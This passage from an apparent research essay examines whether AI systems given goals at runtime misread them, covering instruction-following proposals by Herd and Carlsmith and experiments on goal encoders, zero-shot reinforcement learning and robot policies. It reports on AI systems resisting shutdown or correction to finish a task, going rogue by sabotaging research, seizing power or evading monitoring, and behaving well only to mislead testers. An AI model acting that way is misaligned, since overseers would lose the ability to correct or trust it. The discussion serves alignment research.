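"Inexplicable" may also mean only that nobody had found the pattern yet. Brown and Young's maze agents also faced choices that their training had left open, and they chose in a fairly orderly way. But the researchers knew every agent's full training history and could test each one on 276 pairs of objects. Someone who uses a finished robot or chatbot usually has neither advantage.

### Nothing gained, or something left to solve

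The strong form of the objection is that supplying the goal at runtime achieves nothing, because the error only moves into how the AI reads the goal. A weaker form grants that runtime goals may help a good deal but holds that they leave part of the problem unsolved.

The four steps support only the weak form. They show that the examples don't determine the mapping, but a system could still learn the intended one every time. The strong form also requires that whatever does determine the mapping, such as the network's biases, its pretraining or the choice of pairings, is no more likely to produce the right mapping than fixed-goal training is to produce the right goal. That is an empirical claim, and the evidence is mostly against it.

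Guo and colleagues also scored π0.5 with empty instructions. With the objects swapped, it averaged 8%, compared with 56% when it had the instruction. On the tasks with recombined instructions, it scored 14% with an empty instruction and 38.5% with the real one. So supplying the goal helped a lot even in unfamiliar cases, where the policy often went wrong. But an empty instruction is a weak baseline, since no policy could guess which of 16 tasks the experimenter had in mind. A fairer baseline would be a separate policy for each task, which would need no instruction. Such a policy could also go to the wrong place once somebody moved the objects, though, as the CoinRun agent did.

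Another advantage of a goal-conditioned policy is that it learns one mapping for all its goals, so a demonstration that separates the milk from its old spot is also some evidence about how to treat a request for soup. The carry-over to new scenes in *Beyond Linear Decodability* suggests that networks can use such evidence, though not fully.

The weak form is hard to dispute for the robot policies in these studies. For language agents, the disagreement is about how much remains to be solved. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could accept the first three steps and reply that a language model learns from so many and such varied examples that the surviving mappings differ only in cases nobody cares about. This is a serious reply, though it isn't available for a robot arm with 400 demonstrations. It also requires examples that vary in which goals are paired with which situations, as well as in how words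 are used. Ordinary text contains plenty about what profits and emissions are but far less about how to return to a stated goal after a long run of one's own decisions in favor of another, which several of the stock-trading agents failed to do.

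## The view that a misread goal is the lesser problem

On a third view, a system can misread its goal, but this is a lesser problem than a hidden objective. The original CoinRun agent had no input for instructions, so nobody could tell it to turn back for the coin, and the only remedy was more training. Someone who sees an instructed robot reach for the tape can say "no, the green container". If corrections like this work, supplying the goal at runtime is worthwhile even though the system sometimes misreads it.

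### Correcting one instruction with another

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, makes this case in his online essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). He argues that an AGI given human values to act on would keep pursuing them even if its developers had got them slightly wrong. If following instructions were its central goal instead, it would also follow an instruction to stop, or one that begins "that's not what I meant".

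Herd's system has to learn what people tend to mean by what they say, but not what they want in any deeper sense. He thinks it can learn this by prediction, and in 2024 he estimated that language models already understood people correctly more than 90% of the time. For the remaining cases he relies on the system checking, as a good employee would. An employee asked for a report for the first time repeats back which report it is, where the figures will come from and when it will be ready. One told to create a European division brings the boss possible plans before committing the budget. An employee who is certain that the boss deep down wants a vacation still asks before arranging one.

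Herd also suggests asking the system in advance how it would interpret various commands, then shutting it down and reworking it if the answers are bad. The developers would repeat this as the system became more capable. This takes time, so he assumes that months or years will pass between AI of nearly human ability and AI well beyond it. He accepts that the approach would be much less workable if the change were sudden.

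Checking helps only when the system can tell that it might be wrong. Herd's employee asks questions because they can accurately judge how uncertain the boss's meaning is. A robot policy that has learned the old-spot rule has a definite answer to every request, so nothing in the rule would lead it to ask.

The proposal is also somewhat circular, since a correction is another instruction the system has to interpret. Herd answers that a rough understanding is enough to start with, because people can use it to improve the rest. That is plausible for a robot that confuses two objects but otherwise responds to what people tell it. A policy that follows the usual-object rule, though, would fetch the soup again when someone said "no, the milk". Questioning is limited in a similar way, since it would probably have revealed nothing wrong in the stock-trading models that knew their goal but didn't pursue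 it properly.

### Problems that Herd raised later

A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd was less confident that the approach would be easy but more confident that developers would try it. Some of the problems he lists are mainly about people. An AGI must identify who may give it orders, and handle impostors and groups whose members disagree. Even an AGI that reads every order correctly will carry out foolish or malicious ones, and this gets more dangerous as more people control such systems.

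Another problem is what "follow instructions" means. Herd writes that systems are currently trained to fulfill the last instruction they received. Suppose that instruction was to fetch coffee, and the system is highly capable and treats it as the top priority. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off or gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. Such a system would resist the corrections that made the proposal attractive.

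Herd's best fix is to tell the system that its primary goal is to accept and follow future commands, and that the coffee comes second. But a system that has been switched off can't follow future commands, so this goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown. He therefore suggests a ranked list: shut down if instructed, then stay open to new instructions, then carry out the latest one. He admits that this feels "uncomfortably like a clumsy hack", though he notes that current models can prioritize several goals fairly well. The list specifies which instruction takes priority, but it also gives the system more text to interpret correctly, and GPT-4o mini failed to follow a simpler ordering in the stock-trading test.

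Memory causes a different difficulty, because a system that can reason about how to interpret its goals and remember its conclusions can change its interpretation after training. Herd thinks a system trained only to follow instructions would probably settle on continuing to follow them. But developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, and he finds it much harder to predict how a system trained on this mixture would come to interpret its goals. If he is right, a test of how a system interprets its instructions is reliable only for a limited time, since the system might later adopt a different interpretation.

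Herd deliberately leaves out the general problem of misgeneralization. A reader objected that naming a goal for the system leaves several aspects of that goal unspecified, which is close to the objection that many mappings fit the same training examples. Herd agreed that he was ignoring this and said it deserves separate treatment. This is reasonable, though it limits what his argument can establish. He gives good reasons to think people could repair occasional misreadings in a system that mostly reads instructions correctly, but he doesn't show that training will produce such a system.

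### Whether reading an instruction requires the person's values

Herd's proposal makes the task easier only if working out what people mean is easier than working out what they value. Another reader of the 2025 essay doubted that it is, arguing that following someone's instructions perfectly might amount to sharing their values.

*intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that any instruction in ordinary language is ambiguous, so the system has to either use its own judgment or ask. The answer to its question will contain new ambiguities. At some point the system has to stop asking and act, and to choose that point well it needs a good idea of what the person would object to. It also has to make trade-offs between instructions such as "summarize this document" and "don't leave out anything important". If a request would have consequences the person would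 hate, the system has to distinguish what they want at that moment from what they would endorse on reflection. The post concludes that a system able to do all this would in effect be implementing the person's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought it through, and that a system that fell short would sooner or later depart from what the person intended.

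A clarification usually removes more ambiguity than it adds, so the regress of questions is less serious than it looks. If a robot asks "the milk on the table or the milk in the fridge?" and the person answers "the fridge", very little is left to misunderstand. The robot also doesn't need to know everything the person values, just as a waiter can bring the right dish without knowing the diner's views on religion.

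Still, the post is right that values matter. Herd's good employee, told to increase sales of one product, avoids a strategy that would take those sales from another. The boss never mentioned the other product, so the employee has to know that the boss cares about it. Learning what people mean therefore includes learning about what they value, and how much depends on the task. Fetching milk takes very little. Setting up a European division takes much more, and running it for ten years without supervision might take nearly as much as the post claims. Instructions thus postpone the problem of values, which returns as tasks get larger.

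Herd's own replies are consistent with this view. He agreed with the reader of his 2025 essay that a perfect reading would demand a perfect understanding of the person's values, but said that instruction-following tolerates faults much better, because the person can add detail and the system can ask questions. In a comment on the LessWrong post, he agreed that aligning a system with someone's long-term intent is mostly incoherent, since people don't have many long-term intentions. He means short-term intent, or following an instruction as the person intended it. The post's author answered that the problem also arises in the short term. If a programmer hijacks the channel that carries the instructions, the system can recognize the fraud only if it has some other way of judging what its developers want.

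Knowing more about a person may not always settle what they want. A commenter on Herd's essay gave the example of somebody trying and failing to quit smoking. One could interpret this person as really wanting to quit, which makes the smoking a mistake, or as really wanting to smoke, which makes the attempts to quit a mistake. If the smoker asks for cigarettes, a system that acts on values has to decide which interpretation is correct. An instruction-follower can avoid that decision by fetching the cigarettes by default, perhaps after checking, unless the smoker had told it the day before to refuse.

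### Carlsmith's four steps

Joseph Carlsmith, the philosopher whose risk estimate Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini used, separates the task of getting an AI to follow instructions from the task of choosing them. Carlsmith does this in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), which is about preventing AIs from "going rogue", for example by sabotaging research or seizing power. He calls a situation a "dangerous input" if it gives the AI an option with a real chance of ending human control. On safe inputs the AI has no such option, either because it isn't capable enough or because people have restricted what it can do. Carlsmith spelled out his four steps in a talk later that year:

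1. Get the AI to follow instructions on the safe inputs that people can test.
2. Make sure it isn't behaving well only to mislead the people testing it.
3. Learn enough about how AIs generalize to be justifiably confident that it will also follow instructions on dangerous inputs.
4. Give it instructions that rule out rogue behavior.

He believes completing all four steps would solve the problem. The second step is about the AI's motives, not how it reads its goals. Misread goals can cause failures at the first and third steps, while a misspecified goal is a failure at the fourth.

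Carlsmith expects the fourth step to be the easiest. Early writers on AI risk worried about a version of the King Midas story, in which an AI told to prevent cancer does so by killing everyone who could get it. He replies that by "following instructions" he means following them with common sense, as a human assistant would, and that current models already do this fairly well. Most of the disastrous acts, such as killing people, hacking into data centers and evading human monitoring, also plainly violate almost any reasonable instructions, and ruling them out may take little more than adding "no, seriously, do not kill all humans". His best guess is that if AIs do kill everyone, they will have disobeyed their instructions.

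He is less sure about long instructions that balance several values, since these might permit something terrible in a case nobody anticipated. He suggests having other AIs search for such cases. Some kinds of manipulation and deception are hard even to identify. Carlsmith thinks these cases require the ability to extend human concepts to new situations in ways that people would endorse on reflection, which he discusses in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*.

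This optimism about the fourth step assumes that the first three have succeeded, so that the AI already reads its instructions sensibly. It therefore answers the worry about misspecified goals but does little about misread ones, except that an AI would have to misread "do not kill anyone" very badly to think killing was allowed.

### Generalization without room for mistakes

The objection about misread goals applies most directly to the third step. Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can't safely test whether an AI will refuse to take over the world by giving it the chance, because if it took the chance, they could no longer retrain it. This also limits Herd's argument, because people can correct a mistake only if it leaves them able to.

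Carlsmith points out that people do sometimes get things right the first time, as with the moon landing. He also describes a case that would probably be easy. Suppose an AI never meets fans of the Miami Dolphins, a football team, during training. Its developers train it not to press a button that gives it extra computing power, which would help with most of its tasks. They could also exclude fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills from training, then test whether the AI still avoids pressing the button when it meets those fans. If it does, and if it isn't trying to mislead anyone, there is no special reason to expect Dolphins fans to change its behavior.

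The example works because one group of football fans is much like another. Carlsmith concedes that the move from safe to dangerous inputs may be unlike any change developers can rehearse. Judging which changes are small can also be hard. Swapping the positions of objects looks trivial to a person, but it sharply lowered the scores of the robot policy that Guo and colleagues tested. To avoid adding to the difficulty, Carlsmith wants developers to make an AI more capable only while it is restricted to safe inputs, so that they can study the new version before it gets any dangerous options.

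### How much error an instruction-follower can tolerate

If developers can't rule out every misreading in advance, it matters how much damage a slight one would do. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that instruction-followers can tolerate much more error than AIs that optimize for long-term goals. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives that will lead to catastrophe once the AIs are powerful enough.

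Carlsmith grants that if a very powerful AI optimized the whole future for slightly wrong values, the result could be almost worthless to humans. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that checks whether each available action follows the instructions and rejects any that don't.

He compares this to the difference between recognizing pictures of cats and creating the most cat-like picture possible. A program whose concept of a cat is slightly wrong will still recognize most cats. But if it searches for the picture that best fits its concept, it may find one that fits only because of the error and looks nothing like a cat. He makes the same point about honesty, using an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The AI may still be honest in the unfamiliar situations that matter, just as two honest people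 can disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy in practice.

An example with invented numbers shows the strength and the main weakness of this argument. Suppose an AI can choose among a million plans for making money, of which 100,000 are illegal. Its owner has told it not to break the law, but it slightly misreads this instruction, so it accepts every legal plan and also one in every thousand illegal ones. That leaves 900,000 legal plans and 100 illegal ones. If the AI picks at random from the plans it accepts, the chance that it breaks the law is about 1 in 9,000. But if it picks the most profitable of them, and breaking the law is very profitable, it may well pick one of the 100 illegal plans.

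The misreading is the same in both cases, but in the second the search for profit steers the AI toward it. Carlsmith calls this problem by its usual name, the "nearest unblocked neighbor", and considers it one of the two biggest for his proposal. The other is giving each restriction the right weight, since an AI might override a weak one and become uselessly cautious under a strong one. He also mentions that an AI's concept of lying might stop applying properly if its understanding of the world changed. People will want AIs that pursue ambitious long-term results when told to, so developers can't avoid these problems by building only AIs that follow instructions on modest tasks.

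The argument also concerns small errors, such as a slightly unusual concept of milk, but some known errors are large, such as a robot fetching the soup when someone asks for the milk. Carlsmith's evidence that errors will be small enough comes mainly from current chatbots, which he thinks follow instructions reasonably well in unfamiliar situations. He argues that people could get a great deal of useful work, including safety research, from future AIs that were about as reliable. But he writes that it "seems extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs to refuse power if they are smarter than humans and have strange drives.

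### Where the three views part

The disagreement between the three views comes down to five points, and experiments can examine each of them at least in part.

1. Whether goal encoders preserve goals. Runtime goals can't remove the problem unless the encoder keeps unfamiliar goals distinct, and the objection gives reason to doubt that it always will. Herd's argument can survive some loss, but not if "the soup" and "no, the milk" produce the same latent goal.
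2. Whether the supplied goal governs behavior. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect that it will. If the scene or the agent's own history governs instead, corrections will fail along with the original instruction, so Herd has even more at stake here than they do.
3. Whether wording matters. A system that responds to the meaning of a request should do the same thing when someone rephrases it. If it doesn't, that counts in favor of the objection, although it also gives the user something cheap to try.
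4. Whether people can locate the fault. A better instruction will repair a misspecified goal but may do nothing for a misread one, so somebody has to work out which of the two caused a bad result.
5. Whether people can detect and correct a misread goal more easily than a hidden objective. On the strong form of the objection there should be little difference, while Herd's case depends on a large one. On Carlsmith's dangerous inputs, people would have to find the misreading before the system acted on it.

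## What goal encoders lose or distort on unfamiliar goals

A latent goal is usually a short list of numbers, so the goal encoder that produces it has to leave something out. If the task is to stack cubes, the encoder can safely drop the color of the floor from a picture of the finished stack. But if it maps two goals that call for different actions to the same latent goal, the policy receives the same input for both and has to treat them alike.

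### Two goals at the same distance

Many systems for long tasks have two levels. A planner picks a nearby subgoal and passes it as a latent goal to a controller, which works out the movements that reach it. In HIQL, a well-known example, the encoder learns by predicting value, which in these tasks measures how close the agent is to its goal.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the number line to show how a goal encoder can keep the information needed to predict value but lose the information needed to choose an action. An agent stands on an integer s and can step up or down by one. It loses a point for each step until it reaches the goal g, so the value depends only on the distance |s − g|. An encoder that outputs this distance therefore keeps everything needed to predict the value. If the agent is at 5, goals 4 and 6 are both one step away, so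 the encoder maps both to the latent goal 1. The predicted value, −1, is correct for both, but goal 4 requires a step down and goal 6 a step up, and the policy receives the same input for both. The signed difference s − g would distinguish them, since it is 1 for goal 4 and −1 for goal 6.

Hyeon and colleagues define two properties that separate these cases. Let S be the state, G the goal, Z the latent goal, V the best achievable value and A the optimal action.

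- Z is value-sufficient if I(V; G | S, Z) = 0.
- Z is action-sufficient if I(A; G | S, Z) = 0.

The second expression, a conditional mutual information, measures how many bits the actual goal would add about the right action for someone who already knew the state and the latent goal. If goals 4 and 6 are equally likely, the distance encoder is missing 0 bits about the value and 1 bit about the action, which is all the information needed to choose between up and down.

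That missing bit limits how good the policy can get. Hyeon and colleagues measure a policy's error by how far its action probabilities are from the optimal ones, and prove that this error is the sum of two terms. One is modeling error, which more data and training can reduce. The other is I(A; G | S, Z), which depends on the encoder, so training the policy cannot remove it.

Suppose an agent is at position 5 on a number line, and its goal encoder keeps only the distance to the goal. If goals on both sides were common in training, the agent can only guess which way to go, so it wanders, which is incompetence rather than goal misgeneralization. But if every training goal was above the agent's position, stepping up was always right, and the encoder lost nothing that mattered during training. When given 4 as its goal, this agent steps up to 6, where the distance is 2, then to 7, and keeps climbing.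 It behaves much like the CoinRun agent that ran right regardless of where the coin was.

Action sufficiency is measured as an average over a particular set of states and goals, so an encoder can be action-sufficient for the training goals but not for unfamiliar ones. Hyeon and colleagues propose training the encoder together with the policy to predict good actions, but this remedy has the same limit. They prove that it makes the latent goal approximately action-sufficient, assuming access to the true distribution of states and goals. They acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold when the dataset has poor coverage.

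Researchers tested whether action sufficiency or value sufficiency matters more in practice, using a 4 × 4 grid world where an agent carries a red or a blue cube to a chosen square. The world is small enough to calculate every optimal action exactly. Across a large collection of encoders, success depended much more on action sufficiency than on value sufficiency. An encoder that kept only the direction of the target did well, although it discarded the distances needed to predict value, while one that output only the exact value did badly.

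They then turned to simulated robot arms. In one test they gave the controller perfect subgoals, which ruled out planning errors. A controller with a value-trained encoder still succeeded much less often than one whose encoder had trained with the policy. The value estimates were not to blame, since they rose reliably along the route to the goal. The full system, with its own planner, showed the same pattern:

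| Task | Success with an encoder trained on value | Success with an encoder trained with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% |
| Three cubes | 16% | 41% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% |
| Everyday objects | 56% | 78% |
| Cubes, seen through a camera | 5% | 53% |

Removing the encoder does not solve the problem. When Hyeon and colleagues passed on the raw subgoal, which loses no information, success was 27% with two cubes and 23% with three. They attribute these results to irrelevant detail that the planner has to predict. An encoder needs to discard that detail and keep what the controller uses.

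The test with perfect subgoals is good evidence that value-trained encoders lose information the controller needs, but weaker evidence of goal misgeneralization. Only placing the cube on the wrong spot would count as goal misgeneralization, and a success rate doesn't distinguish that from fumbling the cube.

### Two rooms with one feature

Merging is easier to analyze when the goal is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every state. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent explores without reward during training, then receives a reward function at runtime and has to act on it with no further training. The humanoid controller BFM-Zero works this way.

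It builds on the forward-backward method, which Touati and Ollivier (2021) introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*. The system learns two functions. B(s) describes a state as a place to get to. F(s, a, z) describes the future that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for latent goal z. Training adjusts the two so that the product of F(s, a, z) and B(s′) approximates how much time the agent will go on to spend in state s′, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. As with BFM-Zero, a reward r becomes

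z = E[r(s)B(s)],

where E is the average over states in the training data. (In the original version, r and B can also depend on the action.) The policy then picks the action for which the product of F(s, a, z) and z is highest.

A reward function may cover millions of states, while z may have only 50 or 100 entries. Touati and Ollivier accept that some information is "necessarily lost", and that any part of the reward uncorrelated with B counts as zero. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, works out what remains. If training went perfectly, the policy is optimal for a decoded reward,

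r_z(s) = B(s)ᵀ (E[BBᵀ])⁻¹ z,

which is the closest match to r that a weighted sum of the features in B can give. Some versions of the method apply the matrix (E[BBᵀ])⁻¹ when they compute z rather than afterwards, but the decoded reward is the same.

Consider a building with two rooms that are equally common in the training data and have the same single feature, B = 1. Everywhere else B = 0. Someone wants the robot in the first room and forbids the second, so the rewards are +3 and −1, with 0 elsewhere. If the rooms together make up a fraction p of the training data, then

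z = p × (3 − 1)/2 = p, and E[B²] = p,

so the decoded reward is p/p = +1 in both rooms. The robot goes to one of them and stays there. If the forbidden room is closer, the robot will choose that one, because earlier rewards count for more.

This would be a misread goal in the full sense. The reward function expressed exactly what the person wanted, and the robot navigated well, but it went to a place it had been told to avoid. Real encoders have many features, so two important states will rarely match on all of them. But a milder version does occur. In their experiments, Touati and Ollivier found that the agent's long-range behavior was sound but rewards blurred locally, making neighboring states hard to distinguish.

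A prohibition can also cancel the goal it belongs to. For "reach this state but avoid that one", Touati and Ollivier suggest setting z directly to B(target) − λB(forbidden), where λ sets the weight of the prohibition. In the building, B is the same for both rooms, so z = (1 − λ)B. The robot is drawn to both rooms when λ is below 1 and avoids both when λ is above 1, so no choice of λ sends it only to the target room.

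### No room for doubt about the reward

In this example, the encoder would have produced the same vector z for rewards of +1 and +1, or of +101 and −99. Ollivier proves that, over a group of reward functions that share a z, the policy with the best average score is the one optimal for the group's mean reward. If the agent can reach the state with the highest decoded reward, it goes straight there and stays. It doesn't hedge, even if one reward function in the group makes that state disastrous.

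Ollivier traces this to the whole approach's assumption that the reward is fully known at runtime, which "leaves no space for uncertainties on r". A person who knew only that two rooms averaged +1 might check before entering either. The policy has no reason to check, because z contains a single best guess and no record of how many other rewards would have produced it. This is a problem for Herd's proposal that systems should ask when they are unsure what a person means, because here the encoder discards the evidence that the goal is uncertain.

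One possible remedy is to penalize policies whose score varies widely across the rewards in a group. Ollivier shows that, under a simple assumption about which rewards are likely, this penalty makes an agent spread its time over more states instead of concentrating on one. It isn't obvious how to add the penalty to every training method, but Ollivier finds it simpler in the forward-backward case.

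*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) does allow for some uncertainty. Its agent learns the reward by visiting states and tracks which vectors z remain consistent with what it has observed. It then acts on the most favorable of these vectors, which helps it explore but is a poor policy when some rooms are forbidden. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. When the reward included a component that the features couldn't express, the method did slightly worse on some tasks than a comparison that used independently collected reward data. It represents uncertainty only about the feature weights, so it would not help distinguish two rooms whose features are identical.

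### Better vectors and better features

Some of these errors can be fixed without retraining the policy. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that the usual calculation of z minimizes the total error over all states. If most states have low rewards, it mainly fits those and may give a high decoded reward to a state that should have a low one. Their method adjusts the usual vector to widen the gap between states with high and low true rewards, while keeping the decoded rewards close to the original ones.

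They changed only z and kept the same features and policy. In a medium-sized maze with a four-legged robot, success rose from 78% to 89% with forward-backward features and from 48% to 67% with another set of features. But in one test in a larger maze, success with forward-backward features fell from 52% to 46%.

Where success did rise, the policy must already have had the necessary skill, because only the latent goal had changed. The latent goal was therefore responsible for part of the earlier failure. This comes close to meeting Shah and colleagues' condition for goal misgeneralization, that the system be capable of the intended goal. It is less clear what the robot was doing in the failed runs. A distorted vector could have directed it steadily towards the wrong corner, or given it so little direction that it moved without a clear target.

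The two rooms in the building have the same features, so no adjustment to z could separate them; that would take richer features. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) computes a rough first vector, then uses it to choose a second set of features that can represent finer detail. The method did better on a task that required a robot arm to reach a precise target, which the researchers took as tentative evidence that finer features reduce blurring.

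Making the vector longer also helps in principle. Touati and Ollivier prove that in a finite world nothing has to be lost if z has more entries than there are pairs of states and actions. But Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) show in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that long vectors are harder to train with. Training usually draws values of z in random directions. When z is long, most directions define rewards that give nearly all achievable behaviors about the same score, so the policy learns little from them. When z had 750 or 1,000 entries, the standard methods almost completely failed on two of three simulated bodies.

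Bendib and colleagues instead drew z from stretches of behavior in the training data. Performance improved by 20% on average and held up much better as the vector grew. They note that no choice of training goals can recover rewards that the features cannot represent. Behavior that is possible but rare in the data may also be underrepresented, and an unfamiliar goal is likely to require such behavior.

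Plain incompetence is common in these systems too. The product of F and B estimates how much time the agent will spend in a state, so it should never be negative. In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) found that existing methods produced many negative estimates, and some absurdly large ones, on tasks with a simulated walking body. An agent with such estimates misjudges where its actions lead, so it can fail even with a perfect latent goal. Forward-backward agents still reach about 80% of the performance of agents trained specifically on each task, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The missing 20% probably reflects both misread rewards and poor control, but the scores alone don't show how much is due to each.

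### Goals outside the training range

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran an early systematic test of unfamiliar goals in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*. They began with a point moving on a flat surface. The training paths and goals were mostly in the upper half of a circle, and the test goals were all around that circle and around one twice as large. The goals were plain coordinates, so the policy network did any encoding needed.

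One method produced odd paths, apparently because it overrated actions it had never tried, which is a failure of competence. Another, designed to be pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, stayed in the upper half even when the goal was in the lower half, at least after training on clean demonstrations. This looks more like a misread goal, as though the agent had taken the request to mean some familiar place. But its pessimism could have kept it in the upper half even if it had encoded the goal perfectly.

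Yang and colleagues then tested simulated robot arms and a robot hand on 9 tasks like those in training and 17 that differed, for example because the target was on the other side of the table. Success fell from 60% to 22% for plain imitation, from 69% to 47% for the pessimistic method, and from 91% to 71% for the best version of their own method, which gave more weight to good actions and to rarer pairs of states and goals. These methods are now several years old, but the experiment varied the object's starting side and the target's side separately, which later experiments often don't do.

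In one task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target, after training only on the right side of the table. One method succeeded 53% of the time when only the target was on the unfamiliar side, but 10% when only the object was. Another showed the opposite pattern, with 9% for an unfamiliar target position and 51% for an unfamiliar object position. The first method's results show that a policy can do badly off-distribution without particular difficulty with the goal. Even the second method's 9% is ambiguous, because the policy may have encoded the target's position correctly but not learned the movements needed to reach it.

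In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) designed an encoder to handle unfamiliar goals better. It describes a goal by how long it takes to reach from every other state. On a number line, goals 4 and 6 are both one step from 5, but they are two steps and zero steps from 6, so the full list of distances tells them apart. Park and colleagues prove that the full list is enough for an optimal policy, and that two images of the same goal get the same list if they differ only in irrelevant noise.

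This is consistent with Hyeon and colleagues' warning about distances because the two encoders take different inputs. The encoder in HIQL takes the current state along with the goal, so it can predict value perfectly while keeping only the distance from that one state. The encoder of Park and colleagues takes only the goal. The same latent goal then has to give the right distance from every state, so the encoder must distinguish 4 from 6.

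A complete list is impractical in a large world, so a network learns a compressed approximation. Using this approximation raised average success on 13 simulated tasks from 34% to 41% with one standard learning method. Success rose from 35% to 60% on moving two cubes but fell from 47% to 31% on dribbling a soccer ball.

The worst results came from two puzzles that the robot saw through a camera. A policy that received the raw goal image had a success rate of 22% on one and 65% on the other. With the new encoder, or any of the other learned encoders, the success rate was zero on both. Park and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in processing the goal image separately from the current one. When they made the plain policy process the two images separately, its success rate also fell to zero. Encoding the goal separately can therefore be enough to hurt performance, but these results don't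 show whether the robot was aiming at a wrong arrangement of the puzzle or at nothing in particular.

Park and colleagues also tested off-distribution goals by adding random noise to the goals in three environments. Their encoder withstood the noise better than the raw goals did, which is useful when a camera or sensor is unreliable. But this is a limited test of unfamiliar goals, since a noisy description of a place still refers to the same place.

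### Mazes in which a random code works as well

The strongest evidence against blaming goal encoders comes from *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). In a maze, a computer can calculate the exact distances that Park and colleagues' encoder has to learn. Sakib and colleagues gave the policy these exact distances in place of the learned ones.

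Using the exact distances made little consistent difference. In six of nine comparisons, the results were statistically indistinguishable, while the exact distances did better in two and worse in one. The researchers then corrupted the distances, in one case so badly that faraway goals were ranked roughly in reverse order. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, success fell by only about 5 or 6 percentage points, depending on the learning method, and neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

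Finally, they replaced the distances with random numbers, fixed in advance for each cell of the maze. With one of the learning methods, the robot succeeded 32% of the time, about as often as with the learned distances (32%) or the exact ones (30%). When they attached the same kind of random code to the robot's current position instead, success was about 40 percentage points higher. A more practical version, which expressed the robot's coordinates as a set of waves and needed no map, raised success from 32% to 84%.

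Most of the failures behind the original 32% in this maze were therefore probably failures of competence rather than misread goals. The robot could not tell its own position precisely enough to navigate, and once it could, the same goal codes worked far better. Sakib and colleagues don't know exactly why the position code helps so much, and it did not help in the same way in manipulation tasks.

The experiment provides less evidence about merged goals, because each cell kept its own random code and the policy could still tell goals apart. In Hyeon and colleagues' terms, the codes stayed close to action-sufficient. The corrupted distances also stayed fixed throughout training, so the policy could learn what each distorted code stood for. Sakib and colleagues mainly varied how the codes were arranged, and the results suggest that the arrangement hardly matters here as long as the codes are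 distinct. Raw goal coordinates, which are very similar for neighboring cells, gave only 16% success, half that of the random codes.

It is also weak evidence about unfamiliar goals. A random code contains no information about where its cell is, so a policy can learn what the code means only by training on it. The policy's success suggests that training had covered the test cells. For a cell that training had missed, a random code would be useless, while accurate distances might let the policy work out where to go. Each goal was also a single place in the maze, with nothing to avoid on the way, so there was no prohibition to lose, as there was in the two-room example.

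This is in some tension with the robot-arm results. Hyeon and colleagues' encoder takes the current state as well as the goal, so a better encoder might have helped partly by giving the controller a better representation of the current state. But the test with perfect subgoals and the large gains on the cube tasks are hard to dismiss, and Sakib and colleagues' remedy didn't carry over to manipulation. Most likely, the goal encoder is the bottleneck in only some tasks.

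A better test would record where an agent ends up when it fails. If a robot repeatedly goes to the same wrong place and stays there, and changing only the latent goal sends it to the right one, that is strong evidence of a misread goal. None of the success rates in these studies shows both results. Even if an encoder passed this test, the agent might not pursue the right goal, because a policy can encode the right target and then fail to use it, as some robots do with the object named in an instruction.

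## When the scene overrides the instruction

Robot policies give the clearest examples of a system that receives one goal and acts on another. When the table is familiar from training, many of them will respond to a request for the milk by picking up the soup without fumbling.

### From camera images to movement

A VLA usually has two parts. A vision-language model, pretrained on images and text, breaks the camera images and the instruction into small pieces (tokens) and turns each one into a vector. An action network reads these vectors, along with the position of the robot's arm, and produces a short sequence of movements. In π0.5 and in NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, the action network starts from random numbers and refines them over several passes. Each step of the sequence is a handful of numbers for moving, turning, and opening or closing the gripper. The robot carries out the sequence, takes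 new pictures and starts again.

Researchers fine-tune such a policy to reproduce demonstrated movements. If the images alone are enough to predict the demonstrator's next movement, the network can ignore the instruction without increasing its training error.

In LIBERO, the standard set of simulated tasks, the scene alone is enough to identify the task in one group but not in another. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) checked the task files. The Object group has ten scenes with one task each, always to put a particular item in a basket, so the task can be identified without the instruction. The Goal group has ten tasks in a single kitchen scene, so only the instruction specifies which one to do.

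*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) measured the difference by running trained policies without instructions. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 98.2% of the time on the Object tasks but 10% of the time on the Goal tasks. For π0.5, the figures were 56.6% and 10.2%. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy that never received an instruction. On 24 tabletop tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy trained with instructions. A high score on tasks that a robot can complete without instructions is therefore weak evidence that it follows them.

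### Asking for a different object

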